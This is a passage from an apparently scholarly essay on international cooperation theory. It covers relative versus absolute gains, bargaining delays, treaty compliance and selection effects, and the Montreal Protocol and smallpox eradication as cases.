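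| Uncertainty about future conditions | Adjustable terms, a central body that gathers information, more control for each member |

Trade agreements, for instance, often contain escape clauses that let a government protect an industry from an unexpected surge of imports. Governments would be more likely to break an outright ban on such protection or refuse to sign it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, initially ran for 25 years from 1970, which let its members see how it worked before they extended it indefinitely in 1995.

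Keohane and Martin regard such patterns as useful evidence. States that expected an institution to have no effect would have little reason to care about its exact form. A realist can answer that powerful states care because the form determines who benefits, and the weighted votes of the International Monetary Fund fit that explanation well. But a realist who gives this answer concedes that rules affect outcomes once they exist.

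Keohane himself pointed out that people who use explanations of this kind may find a purpose an institution serves and wrongly conclude that states created it for that purpose. States may have had another reason, or have passed over a better design. The benefit can explain their choice only if governments could have foreseen it.

### Persuasion

In the account so far, institutions have changed states' incentives and what they know about each other, but not their aims. Governments can also cooperate because someone has changed what they want, believe or consider acceptable.

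Domestic pressure is one way states can be brought to cooperate. In *Taking Preferences Seriously* (1997), Andrew Moravcsik argued that a state has no national interest fixed before politics. Groups within society compete to shape its aims, which then affect what it will agree to abroad. A government that depends on exporters may seek a trade agreement that a government dependent on protected farmers would reject, even though the country's place in the international system is the same under both.

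Domestic pressure can even lead a powerful state to make a sacrifice. Between 1807 and 1867, Britain used its navy and money to suppress the Atlantic slave trade. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that about 5,000 Britons died in the effort and that it cost nearly 2 per cent of national income a year. They attributed it mainly to religious reformers who saw slavery as a national sin and held a pivotal position in British politics. The case is hard to reconcile with the view that great powers act only in their narrow self-interest, but it is famous partly because such cases are rare.

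Experts can change what leaders believe about the consequences of a policy. Peter Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of specialists who share an understanding of a problem and its remedies. His best-known case is the effort to clean up the Mediterranean, which began in the 1970s. Algeria had seen pollution control as a threat to its industrial growth but, in Haas's account, became more supportive as marine scientists gained influence within its government. But governments can choose experts who tell them what they want to hear, so experts probably have the most influence when they largely agree and leaders are unsure where their interests lie.

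Norms, or shared standards of proper behaviour, work differently. In 1998, Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how a few committed people persuade some governments to adopt a new standard, how other governments follow because they want to be counted among respectable states, and how people eventually stop questioning it. Nina Tannenwald made a similar argument about nuclear weapons. The United States did not use them in Vietnam, even though the communist forces there had none to retaliate with, and she argued that many American officials had come to see using them as wrong or unthinkable. Realists point instead to the risk of a wider war and the weapons' limited military value there. Both explanations can be true, so the norm's own effect is hard to measure.

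Only part of this belongs to liberal institutionalism. Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger divide theories of international regimes into three groups. Neoliberal theories explain regimes by interests, realist theories by power, and cognitivist theories by knowledge. Haas is a cognitivist on this division, and work on norms mostly belongs to constructivism. Moravcsik is a liberal, but he thinks institutionalism has more in common with realism than with his own theory, because institutionalism and realism both usually take states' aims as given.

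Keohane says that regimes can certainly affect what governments expect, and may also affect what governments value. An Algerian minister who learns that pollution will harm Algeria's own coast can change policy without caring more about other countries, which fits the institutionalist picture of a rational egoist. A British voter who would pay to end slavery elsewhere has an aim beyond self-interest, and Keohane's main argument does not depend on such aims.

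### Security and the division of gains

Mearsheimer objected in 1994 that institutionalists address the wrong problem. He argued that they offer remedies for cheating, mainly in economic affairs, but say little about security or about how partners divide the gains from a deal.

Keohane and Martin reject the view that the argument applies only to economics. Realists say that states prepare for the worst because they lack reliable information about one another, so an institution that supplies such information should be especially important for security. In the stag hunt with a war at stake, a state had to be about 85 per cent sure that its partner would cooperate before cooperating was its own best choice. Inspections that raised its confidence from 70 to 90 per cent would therefore make cooperation its best choice, even if neither side's motives changed.

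They also cite John Duffield's finding that NATO's rules and norms helped keep its members' conventional force levels steadier than theories based only on power would predict. But NATO is an easier case than an agreement between enemies, because its members wanted each other to be strong. A hostile state may refuse inspections that would reveal its plans. The institutionalist reply shows that information can matter in security affairs, but not that rivals will agree to provide it.

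Keohane and Martin accept that early institutionalist work paid too little attention to how gains are divided. They argue that institutions are more useful when the division matters, because members can use them to see who has gained and to even out the gains over time. States need much the same information for reciprocity, since they can't tell whether a return is fair without knowing what each side gave.

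### When a long future makes agreement harder

Fearon (1998), who is sympathetic to game theory, raises the harder version of the objection in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. He argues that theorists were wrong to think cheating and disagreement over terms arise on different kinds of issue, because states that want to cooperate nearly always face both. They must first settle on one of several possible agreements, and they enter a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each can cheat, only after that.

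His model has two states and two possible agreements, and each state prefers a different one. Either state can give way at any time, but until one does, both lose out from having no agreement. A long shadow of the future makes both agreements easier to enforce, as explained above. But it also gives both states reason to hold out, because the one that gets its preferred agreement will enjoy the better terms for longer, and a state that cares almost as much about next year as about this one loses little by waiting.

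Write *x* and *y* for what one state gets each year from its preferred agreement and from the other one, *c*₁ and *c*₂ for what each state loses each year without an agreement, and *r* for the rate at which both discount the future, so that a low *r* means a long shadow. If the states do not settle at once, the average wait is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]).

The patience that makes states' promises credible also makes agreement harder to reach. If *x* = 1, *y* = 0 and each state bears a yearly cost of 5, winning the argument is worth only a fifth more than losing it. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the average wait is one year, and the chance of agreement within a year is about 63 per cent. For more patient states, with a rate of 2 per cent, the average wait is five years, and the chance of agreement within the first year falls to about 18 per cent.

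Fearon finds this pattern in trade talks. In the Kennedy Round, a set of negotiations in the 1960s under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, governments made the key concessions only in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. In the Uruguay Round of the 1980s and 1990s, the United States and the European Community let several deadlines pass while each waited for the other to yield on farm subsidies. Fearon suggests that the governments bargained so hard because they expected the agreement to last.

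He reads the early Cold War similarly. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely. The United States therefore had great bargaining power, which Dulles thought it should not "cheaply" give up. On this reading, Washington accepted a continuing arms race because it expected better terms if it held out, not because it wanted the race to go on for ever.

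One reason for caution is that the model allows only two agreements, so states cannot split the difference. Fearon acknowledges that bargaining theory gives no clear answer about delay once states can make many offers. He also notes that it is hard to measure how much a government values the future, and that complexity and domestic politics slow negotiations too. His examples are clearer evidence that governments hold out for better terms than that they do so because they are patient.

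The model does help explain why studies of actual negotiations so often find governments arguing over terms rather than worrying about cheating. Governments that see no way to enforce an agreement may never negotiate seriously, so researchers who study only serious negotiations will miss the cases where fear of cheating did the most damage.

Fearon's argument also implies that institutions can help states agree on terms. Negotiators can look to past agreements for a fair compromise, rules can determine who makes offers and when, and governments may settle because they do not want the blame for damaging a valuable forum. In talks among many states, the others may go ahead without a government that holds out. France and Germany used this threat against Britain during the negotiations over the Single European Act of 1986, which committed the European Community to a single market. But a state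 whose participation is essential, as a great power's often is, has little to fear from exclusion.

Governments may make similar demands whether they want a better deal or fear a partner's gains. A government that only wants better terms may still accept worse ones if holding out would hurt it more, but one that fears its partner's gains may refuse because the deal could make the partner strong enough to extract more concessions later. Tit for tat offers little protection in that case, since the weakened state may no longer be able to retaliate.

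## Does fear of a rival's gains prevent agreement?

Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that institutionalists had misread realism by concentrating on cheating. A state may also have reason to fear a deal that its partner keeps faithfully if the partner gains more from it, because even a friend can become domineering once it is stronger.

Grieco argued that institutionalists had missed this danger because the states in their games consider only their own payoffs. Arthur Stein, one of the theorists he criticised, acknowledged that this was "a liberal, not mercantilist, view of self-interest". Tit for tat, for example, won Axelrod's tournaments overall but never outscored the opponent it was playing, so its success would do little to reassure a state with only one serious rival.

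### Grieco's formula

Grieco put the idea in a formula. Let V be a state's own gain from a deal, W its partner's gain, and k the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. The deal is then worth

U = V − k(W − V)

to the state, which accepts if U is positive. Grieco thought k was always above zero, even between allies, but that it varied. It should be higher towards an old enemy, on military matters, for a state that has been losing ground, and where the partner can easily turn its gains into power.

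Suppose a deal would bring 5 to state A and 8 to state B, and k is the weight a state gives to the gap between their gains. If A's k is 1, the deal is worth 5 − 3 = 2 to A, so it accepts. If A's k is 2, the deal is worth 5 − 6 = −1, so A gives up a gain of 5 to stop B from getting 8. A refuses when its k is above V/(W − V), where V is A's gain and W is B's. In this example, that threshold is 5/3. B wants the deal whatever its own k because it gets the larger share.

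B could save the deal with a side payment, such as cash or a concession on another issue. Each unit that B pays raises A's gain by one and narrows the gap by two, so even if k is 2, A will accept the deal with any payment over 0.2. If B pays 1.5, both gain 6.5 and A accepts however high k is. Fear of relative gains therefore can't block a deal by itself if the two states can divide the benefits as they like.

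In practice, states often can't divide gains equally. A lead in some technology is hard to split, and governments may not know in advance who will gain more. They may also disagree about what an equal division is. If A's economy is half the size of B's, equal gains make A grow twice as fast, so B may object. Grieco thought agreements could break down for lack of a "balanced sharing" of gains and costs. In *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations*, a review that covers Grieco's later book, Milner (1992) noted that scholars had done too little work on what leaders regard as balanced.

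Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found that Grieco's formula doesn't quite match his prose. Grieco wrote that a state will refuse, leave or sharply limit an arrangement if it believes its partners are gaining more. But under the formula, if a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, the state accepts because U is still positive, at 0.5. The formula seems the better guide, since states do sign unequal deals.

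Lieshout's more serious objection is that Grieco ignores what happens without a deal. A state that expects a common enemy to destroy it if it stands alone will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more. To account for this, we need to compare U with and without the deal. Suppose that without the deal A would lose 10 and B would lose nothing. At k = 2, A's U would be −30 without the deal and −1 with it, so A would sign.

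Lieshout also expects k to depend on how close the two states are in power. A state with a large lead can let a weaker partner catch up a little, while near-equals may see even a small gain by the other as a threat. This would help explain why the United States encouraged Western Europe to recover and unite after 1945. It would also fit American policy towards China, whose growth worried the United States little when the gap was wide and much more as it narrowed.

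### Where the fear comes from

A formula with an unexplained k can fit any outcome, because an observer can always say that k was high when a state refused and low when it accepted. Robert Powell made a related complaint in 1991. According to Miller's *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), Powell's complaint was that the two schools were arguing about what preferences to assume, which no evidence about behaviour could settle. Powell instead assumed that states care only about their own absolute gains, and asked when this would make them act as if they cared about relative ones. He concluded that they do when a partner could use its advantage to attack them.

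In a simplified example, two states each have wealth of 50 and an even chance of winning a war. The winner takes everything, and each side bears the cost of fighting. Neither attacks, because war would leave it with, on average, 50 minus that cost. The earlier deal would raise A's wealth to 55 and B's to 58. Suppose B's lead also raises its chance of winning to 60 per cent. War is then worth 0.6 × 113 = 67.8 to B before costs.

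| | War costs each side 20 | War costs each side 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B's payoff after the deal if it stays at peace | 58 | 58 |
| B's payoff after the deal if it attacks | 47.8 | 62.8 |
| What A can expect if it signs | 55 | 40.2 |
| What A has if it refuses | 50 | 50 |
| A's choice | Sign | Refuse |

In both columns, A wants to be as rich as possible. When war is cheap, A refuses because B would then attack and has no way to commit itself not to. A side payment of 1.5 would again solve the problem by making A and B equal.

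The result depends heavily on how much B's lead helps it in war, and a 60 per cent chance of winning is a high estimate for a lead of 3. If the lead raised B's chance only to 52 per cent, B would attack only if its losses from war were less than about 0.8. Even if B attacked, A would expect to end up with more than 50, so it would sign.

Powell added in 1994 that a state's concern about relative gains is an effect of its security situation, including the offence-defence balance that Jervis described, and that scholars had mistaken this effect for a cause. If so, two nuclear-armed rivals should be fairly relaxed about each other's economic growth, because war between them would be ruinous. The Cold War supports this only in part. The United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom, concentrating on goods with military uses, as Powell would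 expect. But the restrictions lasted for decades after each superpower could destroy the other, so fear of outright attack was probably not the only reason for them.

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco called Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Obvious candidates include a faster-growing rival's ability to outspend a state in an arms race, win over its allies, or hold out longer in the next negotiation, all without going to war. Powell argued that it is useful to work with different assumptions about what states want and what constrains them.

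Miller is more dismissive of the debate. He follows the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner in arguing that anything important enough to fight over can be divided, and that one side's larger share is always the other's smaller one, so all such gains are relative. When India and China agreed in 1993 to respect the existing line along their disputed border, India accepted less than it wanted. Miller describes any goodwill that followed as a dividend rather than an absolute gain. But a quieter border can leave both countries better off than a continuing quarrel, whatever we call the benefit. Like Fearon's model, Wagner's argument shows that states will argue over shares, but it doesn't follow that they will fail to agree.

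### More than two states

So far A has compared itself only with B. Duncan Snidal, who later co-wrote the work on institutional design, showed in 1991 that adding other states changes the result.

Suppose a deal would give state A a gain of 5 and state B a gain of 8, and A cares only about how its gains compare with those of other states, all weighted equally. If B is the only other state, A refuses because it would fall 3 behind. If there is also a third state, C, which takes no part in the deal, A still falls 3 behind B but moves 5 ahead of C. Its average relative gain is 1, so it accepts. With ten other states, of which only B is in the deal, the average is 4.2, close to the 5 that A would count if it ignored relative gains. States left out of the deal, such as C, lose ground to both A and B, which gives them a reason to seek deals of their own. Concern for relative gains can therefore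 encourage cooperation in a world of many similar states.

Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. The assumption of equal weights is the easiest to doubt, because a great power worries far more about its main rival than about everyone else. If A gives B nine-tenths of the weight and all the others together one-tenth, A's weighted relative gain is 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 5 = −2.2, and A refuses again. In this example, the deal fails whenever B has more than five-eighths of the weight. Two dominant rivals may therefore behave much as they would in Snidal's two-state case, even though the real world has nearly 200 states.

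Snidal answered with a further proof that his main result did not depend on the assumptions Grieco objected to. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argues that the result rests on two other assumptions that are implicit and inaccurate. One concerns whether states compare the raw amounts they gain or their gains relative to the size of their economies. This matters because, as with the two economies of different sizes, a deal that gives both states equal amounts can give the smaller one a proportionally larger gain.

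I would not expect more algebra to resolve this, because the weights are a fact about governments.

 How much more Washington worries about Beijing than about Delhi has to come from evidence of what it does.

### Evidence from trade

In *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), Grieco tested his argument on the Tokyo Round, a set of trade negotiations that ended in 1979. The round produced several codes on non-tariff barriers, which are obstacles to trade other than import taxes, such as technical standards that foreign goods can't easily meet. Grieco compared how well the United States and the European Community worked together under different codes in the following years. They cooperated fairly well on the rules for valuing goods at customs and badly on government purchasing and technical standards.

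Fear of cheating did not explain the difference well. The same two parties dealt with each other constantly under all the codes, and institutionalists expect cooperation to work in that setting. Grieco argued that the Community held back where it expected the Americans to gain more.

The finding is striking because the two sides were close allies. It also fits poorly with Powell's version of the argument, since the Europeans did not expect an American attack. Domestic politics offers another explanation, because European manufacturers that relied on government orders had good reason to resist American competition, whether or not their governments cared about the balance of power. Milner's main complaint about research on cooperation in this period was that it neglected domestic politics, and Grieco's evidence is hard to interpret without considering it.

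In *Trading with the Enemy* (1996), Peter Liberman found that military rivals often went on trading as relations worsened, though they should be a much easier case for Grieco's argument. Germany was one of Britain's best customers in the years before 1914, when the two were building fleets against each other. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until the summer of 1941, a few months before Pearl Harbor. There were several great powers in both periods, so a government that gave up trade with a rival might lose the business to a third country. This roughly fits Snidal's model, as do the tighter Western trade controls of the Cold War, when there were only two superpowers.

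Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield found a similar pattern in trade statistics. Major powers traded more with their allies than with other states, and alliances made more difference when there were two great powers than when there were several. They argue that trade makes a partner richer and so frees resources for its army, which is welcome in an ally but dangerous in an enemy. The pattern is good evidence that security affects trade, but weaker evidence that concern about relative gains does, because a government may also avoid trading with an enemy for fear that a war will interrupt supplies.

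Officials sometimes say openly that they fear a rival's gains. Michael Mastanduno studied American policy towards Japanese industry in the late 1980s, when many in Washington feared that Japan would overtake the United States in advanced technology. He found clear signs that policymakers were seeking relative gains, although Japan was an ally. In 1989, for example, the US administration reopened an agreement to develop a fighter aircraft with Japan and obtained tighter limits on the technology it would share. But this fear did not decide every case. The same administration declined to fund an American effort to match Japan in high-definition television.

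### Evidence from surveys

Experiments on public opinion, unlike historical studies, can change which country gains while holding everything else constant. David Rousseau asked students at four American universities, and separately members of the public in Virginia, about a trade agreement that would give the United States small gains and another country major gains. Respondents were more supportive when the other country was Russia or Canada than when it was China or Japan. Japan was an ally and Russia had recently been the main enemy, so respondents seem to have been thinking about economic rivalry at least as much as military danger.

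Richard Herrmann, Philip Tetlock and Matthew Diascro tested Americans' views on trade with twelve scenarios that varied the division of gains, the partner's wealth and whether the partner was an ally or an enemy. Support for restricting trade was strongest when the United States gained less than a partner that was both rich and hostile. This is close to what Grieco's k, his term for a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, would imply.

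The results in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (Mutz and Kim 2017) look much less favourable to him. In December 2013, Mutz and Kim described a proposed trade policy to 2,350 Americans from a representative sample they had surveyed earlier. Some respondents read that it would create jobs in both countries, others that it would create jobs in the United States and destroy them abroad, and the rest that it would create jobs abroad and destroy them in the United States. Average support on a four-point scale was 2.74 when both countries gained and 2.78 when only the United States did, a difference that could easily be chance. The only groups that preferred the partner to lose were people who saw trade as a contest in which one country's gain is another's loss and people who favoured hierarchy between groups in general.

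Most respondents still put their own country first. When one American would lose a job and 1,000 foreigners would gain one, only 22 per cent were in favour. But valuing compatriots more than foreigners is national self-interest, and is compatible with caring only about absolute gains. The number of foreign jobs needed to offset one lost at home also differs between countries. Mutz and Lee (2020), in *How Much Is One American Worth*, ran similar experiments in the United States and Canada, and Political Science Now's *In New APSR Article, Political Scientists Ask How Much Is One American* reports that for Canadians about ten were enough.

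Comparing a deal in which both sides gain with one in which the partner loses can hide how much people care about relative gains. Some may like the relative advantage while others dislike harming foreigners, and the two reactions can cancel out. An online experiment with 1,733 Americans in August 2018, early in the trade war with China, separated these reactions by asking about a proposal to remove import limits that would benefit both countries. Half of the respondents also read that the other country would gain significantly more. That information lowered support by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale when the partner was China, but by only 0.29 when it was an unnamed country.

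Other respondents considered import limits that would help Americans and hurt the partner. Support fell when they learned that the partner would lose much more than Americans gained, by 0.80 for the unnamed country and by 0.57 for China. If only relative gains mattered, support should have risen. In their written reasons, respondents mentioned harm to foreigners more often but did not express more worry about retaliation. People disliked falling behind, especially behind China, but many also objected to hurting others to get ahead.

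Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2022) ran parallel surveys in both countries. They link trade tensions to citizens' growing concern about unequal gains, and argue that this concern should make people in the declining power more critical of cooperation than people in the rising one. That would match Grieco's expectation that a declining state has a higher k.

These experiments all measure what citizens think about trade, and most were done in the United States. Governments negotiating over weapons have more information and more at stake. The experiments make it harder to claim that everyone always cares about relative gains, but they can't show how strongly a government would react to a rival's military advantage.

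### When relative gains prevent agreement

By 1993 Powell and Snidal were both presenting their work as a contribution to a theory that drew on realism and institutionalism alike. Grieco did not accept all of it, but the useful question had become when relative gains matter. Taken with the later evidence, the exchange suggests that they are most likely to prevent agreement under these conditions:

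- The partner can turn its gains into military strength or bargaining power before the other side can catch up. Advanced chips, which the United States restricts for sale to China, are a more likely source of trouble than soya beans.
- Force is a live possibility, because war looks cheap or a small lead could decide it. Grieco would add that a state may fear pressure from a stronger partner even when it does not fear attack.
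- Two rivals of similar strength worry mainly about each other. If several states are comparable, refusing a deal may only leave a state behind the others that accept.
- The states can't even out the gains, because the benefit is indivisible, nobody can measure it in advance, or they disagree about what a balanced division would be.
- Life without the deal is tolerable. A state that expects a disaster if talks fail has much less reason to care that its rival will gain more from preventing it.

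## Do treaties change what powerful states do?

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign. Institutionalists can take this as evidence that treaties work, but realists can answer that governments sign only treaties that require what they already meant to do. Suppose 100 states consider a treaty against dumping waste at sea. Sixty have already stopped dumping, and only those 60 sign. Every signatory complies while the other 40 states keep dumping, yet the treaty has changed nothing. Researchers call this the selection problem, and they have spent decades trying to correct for it.

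### Compliance and depth

In the early 1990s, the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states usually comply with treaties and rarely violate them on purpose. More often the treaty is vague, the government lacks money or skilled officials, or the economy has changed in ways the government couldn't control. The Chayeses therefore saw little use for punishment, which is costly and which only strong states can impose. They preferred clarifying the rules, helping struggling governments, and making each state's conduct visible to the others.

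Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is high but doubt that it proves much. They imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras with few rehearsals make no more mistakes than orchestras with many, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that the orchestras with few rehearsals chose easier music. Governments can likewise choose treaties that are easy to comply with. The paper therefore judges a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done without the treaty.

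Their model explains why deeper treaties should come with stronger punishment. In it, two countries would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without a treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if a country that cheats faces two rounds of retaliation. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so retaliation has to last longer. Beyond a cut of about 37 per cent, even permanent retaliation isn't enough to deter cheating. The figures depend on the assumed payoffs, but the pattern follows from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where states need a higher δ to keep cooperating if T − R rises faster than T − P.

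Trade fits this pattern. Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) authorised retaliation only once. When they agreed to much deeper commitments in the Uruguay Round, they also created the World Trade Organization (WTO), where a member that wins a complaint can retaliate unless every member objects. Downs and colleagues doubt that governments would have accepted the deeper commitments without this stronger enforcement.

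The United States has since weakened that system. It objected to rulings by the WTO's appeals body, many of them against American duties on imports, and began blocking the appointment of new judges in 2017. The body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can delay retaliation by filing an appeal that can't be heard. Mearsheimer would expect roughly this behavior from the most powerful member, which accepted enforcement when it expected to benefit and disabled it when the rulings became inconvenient.

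### A dispute over one article

Researchers have debated the selection problem in most detail using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Countries that accept Article VIII promise not to restrict payments to foreigners for ordinary transactions such as imports. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely than similar non-signatories to impose such restrictions.

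Von Stein (2005) interpreted the same data differently in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*. The data covered up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26 per cent of the years observed and non-signatories in 76 per cent. But among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before signing. The Fund discouraged countries from signing until they had removed most of their restrictions, so comparing signatories with non-signatories doesn't isolate the effect of signing.

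Von Stein's statistical model allowed for influences that can't be measured directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets, but might affect both whether it signs and whether it restricts payments. By this estimate, signing made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a country lifted them, and had almost no effect after that. She concluded that Article VIII mainly screens countries by identifying those that intend to behave well.

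Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen the states that join and constrain them afterward. A government that expects to face consequences for breaking a promise will sign only if it thinks it can keep it, so screening is a sign that the treaty constrains states. The treaty may even have caused some of the reforms that governments made before signing, because they were preparing to join.

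They also found a fault in von Stein's method. One of its variables identified the signatories almost perfectly, so the estimates would not have converged on the right answer even with unlimited data. When they removed the correction for selection but kept her other choices, the first-year effect rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points. Most of the gap between her result and Simmons's therefore came from technical decisions, such as how to allow for the passage of time.

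Simmons and Hopkins instead matched countries that signed with countries that had been similar in the preceding years but did not sign. They found matches for 42 to 47 of 66 signatories. They estimated that signing lowered the chance of restrictions in the following year by 24.2 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 3.9 to 43.1, so the true effect could be small or very large.

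Matching can't correct for differences that nobody has measured, which was von Stein's original worry. In *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) re-examined the case using a model that allows for such differences under weaker assumptions than hers. They found that Article VIII both screens and constrains, and that the constraint is smaller than Simmons first estimated but lasts much longer. This is probably the best answer so far, but it is limited evidence about great powers. The United States accepted Article VIII in 1946, and the main Western European countries and Japan had done so by 1964, all before the data begin. Most of the countries that accepted it later were weaker and had more reason to care about the Fund's approval.

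### Evidence from many treaties

The broadest review so far, published by Steven Hoffman and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022, collected 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. Some may have done harm, perhaps because repressive governments win diplomatic credit for signing and then face few consequences. Poirier and Hoffman summarise the findings for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*.

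Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature linked to better results, while provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such link. This fits poorly with Keohane's expectation that institutions work largely by telling members what the others are doing. However, states may add inspections mainly where they trust each other least, which would make inspections look useless even if they helped. Enforcement may also look more effective than it is, because governments may accept penalties mainly where they already mean to comply. The reviewers also converted every result to a common scale based on statistical significance, so a small effect found in a large study can count for more than a large effect found in a small study.

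For some time, economists were unsure whether even trade treaties increased trade. They test this with gravity equations, which predict trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. If the treaties work, members of the WTO or GATT should trade more than the equations predict. In *Do We Really Know That the WTO Increases Trade?*, Rose used data on 175 countries over more than fifty years and found little evidence that members traded more.

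In reply, Arvind Subramanian and Shang-Jin Wei found that membership had greatly increased the imports of industrial countries, which had cut their tariffs, but not those of many developing countries, which the rules had largely excused from tariff cuts. Judith Goldstein, Douglas Rivers and Michael Tomz pointed out that Rose had counted many colonies and newly independent states as outsiders although they had GATT rights and duties. Once they reclassified these, the agreement appeared to raise trade substantially. Chang and Lee (2007) also contradicted Rose in *The WTO Trade Effect*, using matching methods.

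In *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, Campos, Larch and colleagues (2025) gathered 2,547 estimates from 71 papers. On average, trade was 23 per cent higher when both countries were members and 14 per cent higher when only one was, and they found no sign that journals had favoured positive results. Their own estimates of the increase when both were members ranged from 38 to 54 per cent. The effect tended to be smaller between advanced economies than in trade involving developing ones. Rose's doubts now look mistaken. Subramanian and Wei found that membership raised trade most where it required real cuts in trade barriers, which suggests that the depth of an agreement matters.

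### Agreements that enforce themselves

No authority above states can enforce a treaty, so a treaty binds a great power only if keeping it is in that power's interest. The economist Scott Barrett calls an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. He showed in the 1990s that such agreements often achieve least when the world would benefit most from cooperation.

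In a simplified version of his model, 100 identical countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 10, and each cut brings a benefit *b* to every country. If *b* is below 10, no country will cut alone. A group of *k* countries gains from cutting together if *kb* is at least 10, and the smallest such group is the only stable one. If a member leaves that group, the rest no longer gain from cutting, so they stop, and the country that left is worse off. In any larger group, a member can leave, save 10, and still benefit from the others' cuts.

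| | *b* = 4 | *b* = 0.11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Countries that join | 3 | 91 |
| Net gain to each member | 2 | 0.01 |
| Net gain to each outsider | 12 | 10.01 |
| Net gain to each country if all 100 cut | 390 | 1 |
| Share of the possible total gain achieved | 3% | 91% |

The treaty with 91 members has so many here because there is so little to gain, even though it looks far more successful than the one with three. Real countries differ in two ways that help. A very large country may gain enough to act alone, as in the sea-lane example. And if members can punish outsiders without much harm to themselves, for example by refusing to trade with them, outsiders may do better by joining.

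### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of a treaty that worked. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone protecting people from ultraviolet light. Members first agreed to halve production by the end of the 1990s, and in the early 1990s they tightened this to an almost complete ban.

The United States stood to gain from the Montreal Protocol's cuts even if no other country made them. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion up to 2075 and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the estimated benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion.

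DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had opposed regulation but supported international limits from 1986. A lawsuit by environmentalists was already pushing the American government towards regulation at home, and DuPont preferred rules that also applied to its foreign competitors. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it was well placed to sell substitutes, which would be profitable only if CFCs became scarce.

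James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that the pattern of countries' early cuts matched what one would expect if each had followed its own interest. Downs and colleagues quote Murdoch and Sandler's suggestion that the protocol may have been "more symbolic than a true instance of a cooperative equilibrium", and add that most of the cuts came before ratification. They also quote Barrett's view at the time that the protocol may not have raised the world's net benefits by much.

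The treaty also changed the position of China and India, which were expanding production and stayed out at first. Members could not trade in CFCs with outsiders, and later could not import certain products containing them, so a country that stayed out risked losing markets. In 1990 members also created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer ones the extra cost of switching to substitutes. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, and eventually every state joined. In his 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft*, Barrett gave the trade restrictions much of the credit. The American estimates suggest that acting with other countries, rather than without them, was worth about $2.2 trillion to the United States alone.

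Later events also partly support the Chayeses. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Although no other member had imposed sanctions, the Chinese government inspected factories and shut down illegal production, and emissions fell again within about two years.

In 2016 the members extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes that don't harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The US Senate approved the extension by 69 votes to 27 in 2022, although it has never approved a treaty with binding limits on carbon dioxide. American companies made the next generation of substitutes, and the extension provides for restrictions on trade with countries that don't join.

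### Smallpox

In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease at home but kept importing cases from Asia. The campaign made slow progress until 1967, when WHO intensified it under an American doctor, D. A. Henderson. The Soviet Union supplied more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States supplied money and specialists. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

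The smallpox programme cost about $300 million from 1967, and the affected countries paid around two-thirds of that. The United States alone had been spending about $150 million a year to protect itself from the disease, so it could have paid the full cost and recovered it in about two years. Barrett estimated that the benefits to the world were more than 150 times the cost.

The United States could have paid for smallpox eradication by itself, but it still needed every other infected country to take part, because any one of them could reinfect the rest. This made the problem a stag hunt. No government gained from keeping the disease, so the campaign didn't need penalties for cheating. It needed money, organisation and confidence that others would finish the job, and reliable information was enough to keep it going. A simple forked needle and a freeze-dried vaccine that survived hot climates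 made the campaign practical.

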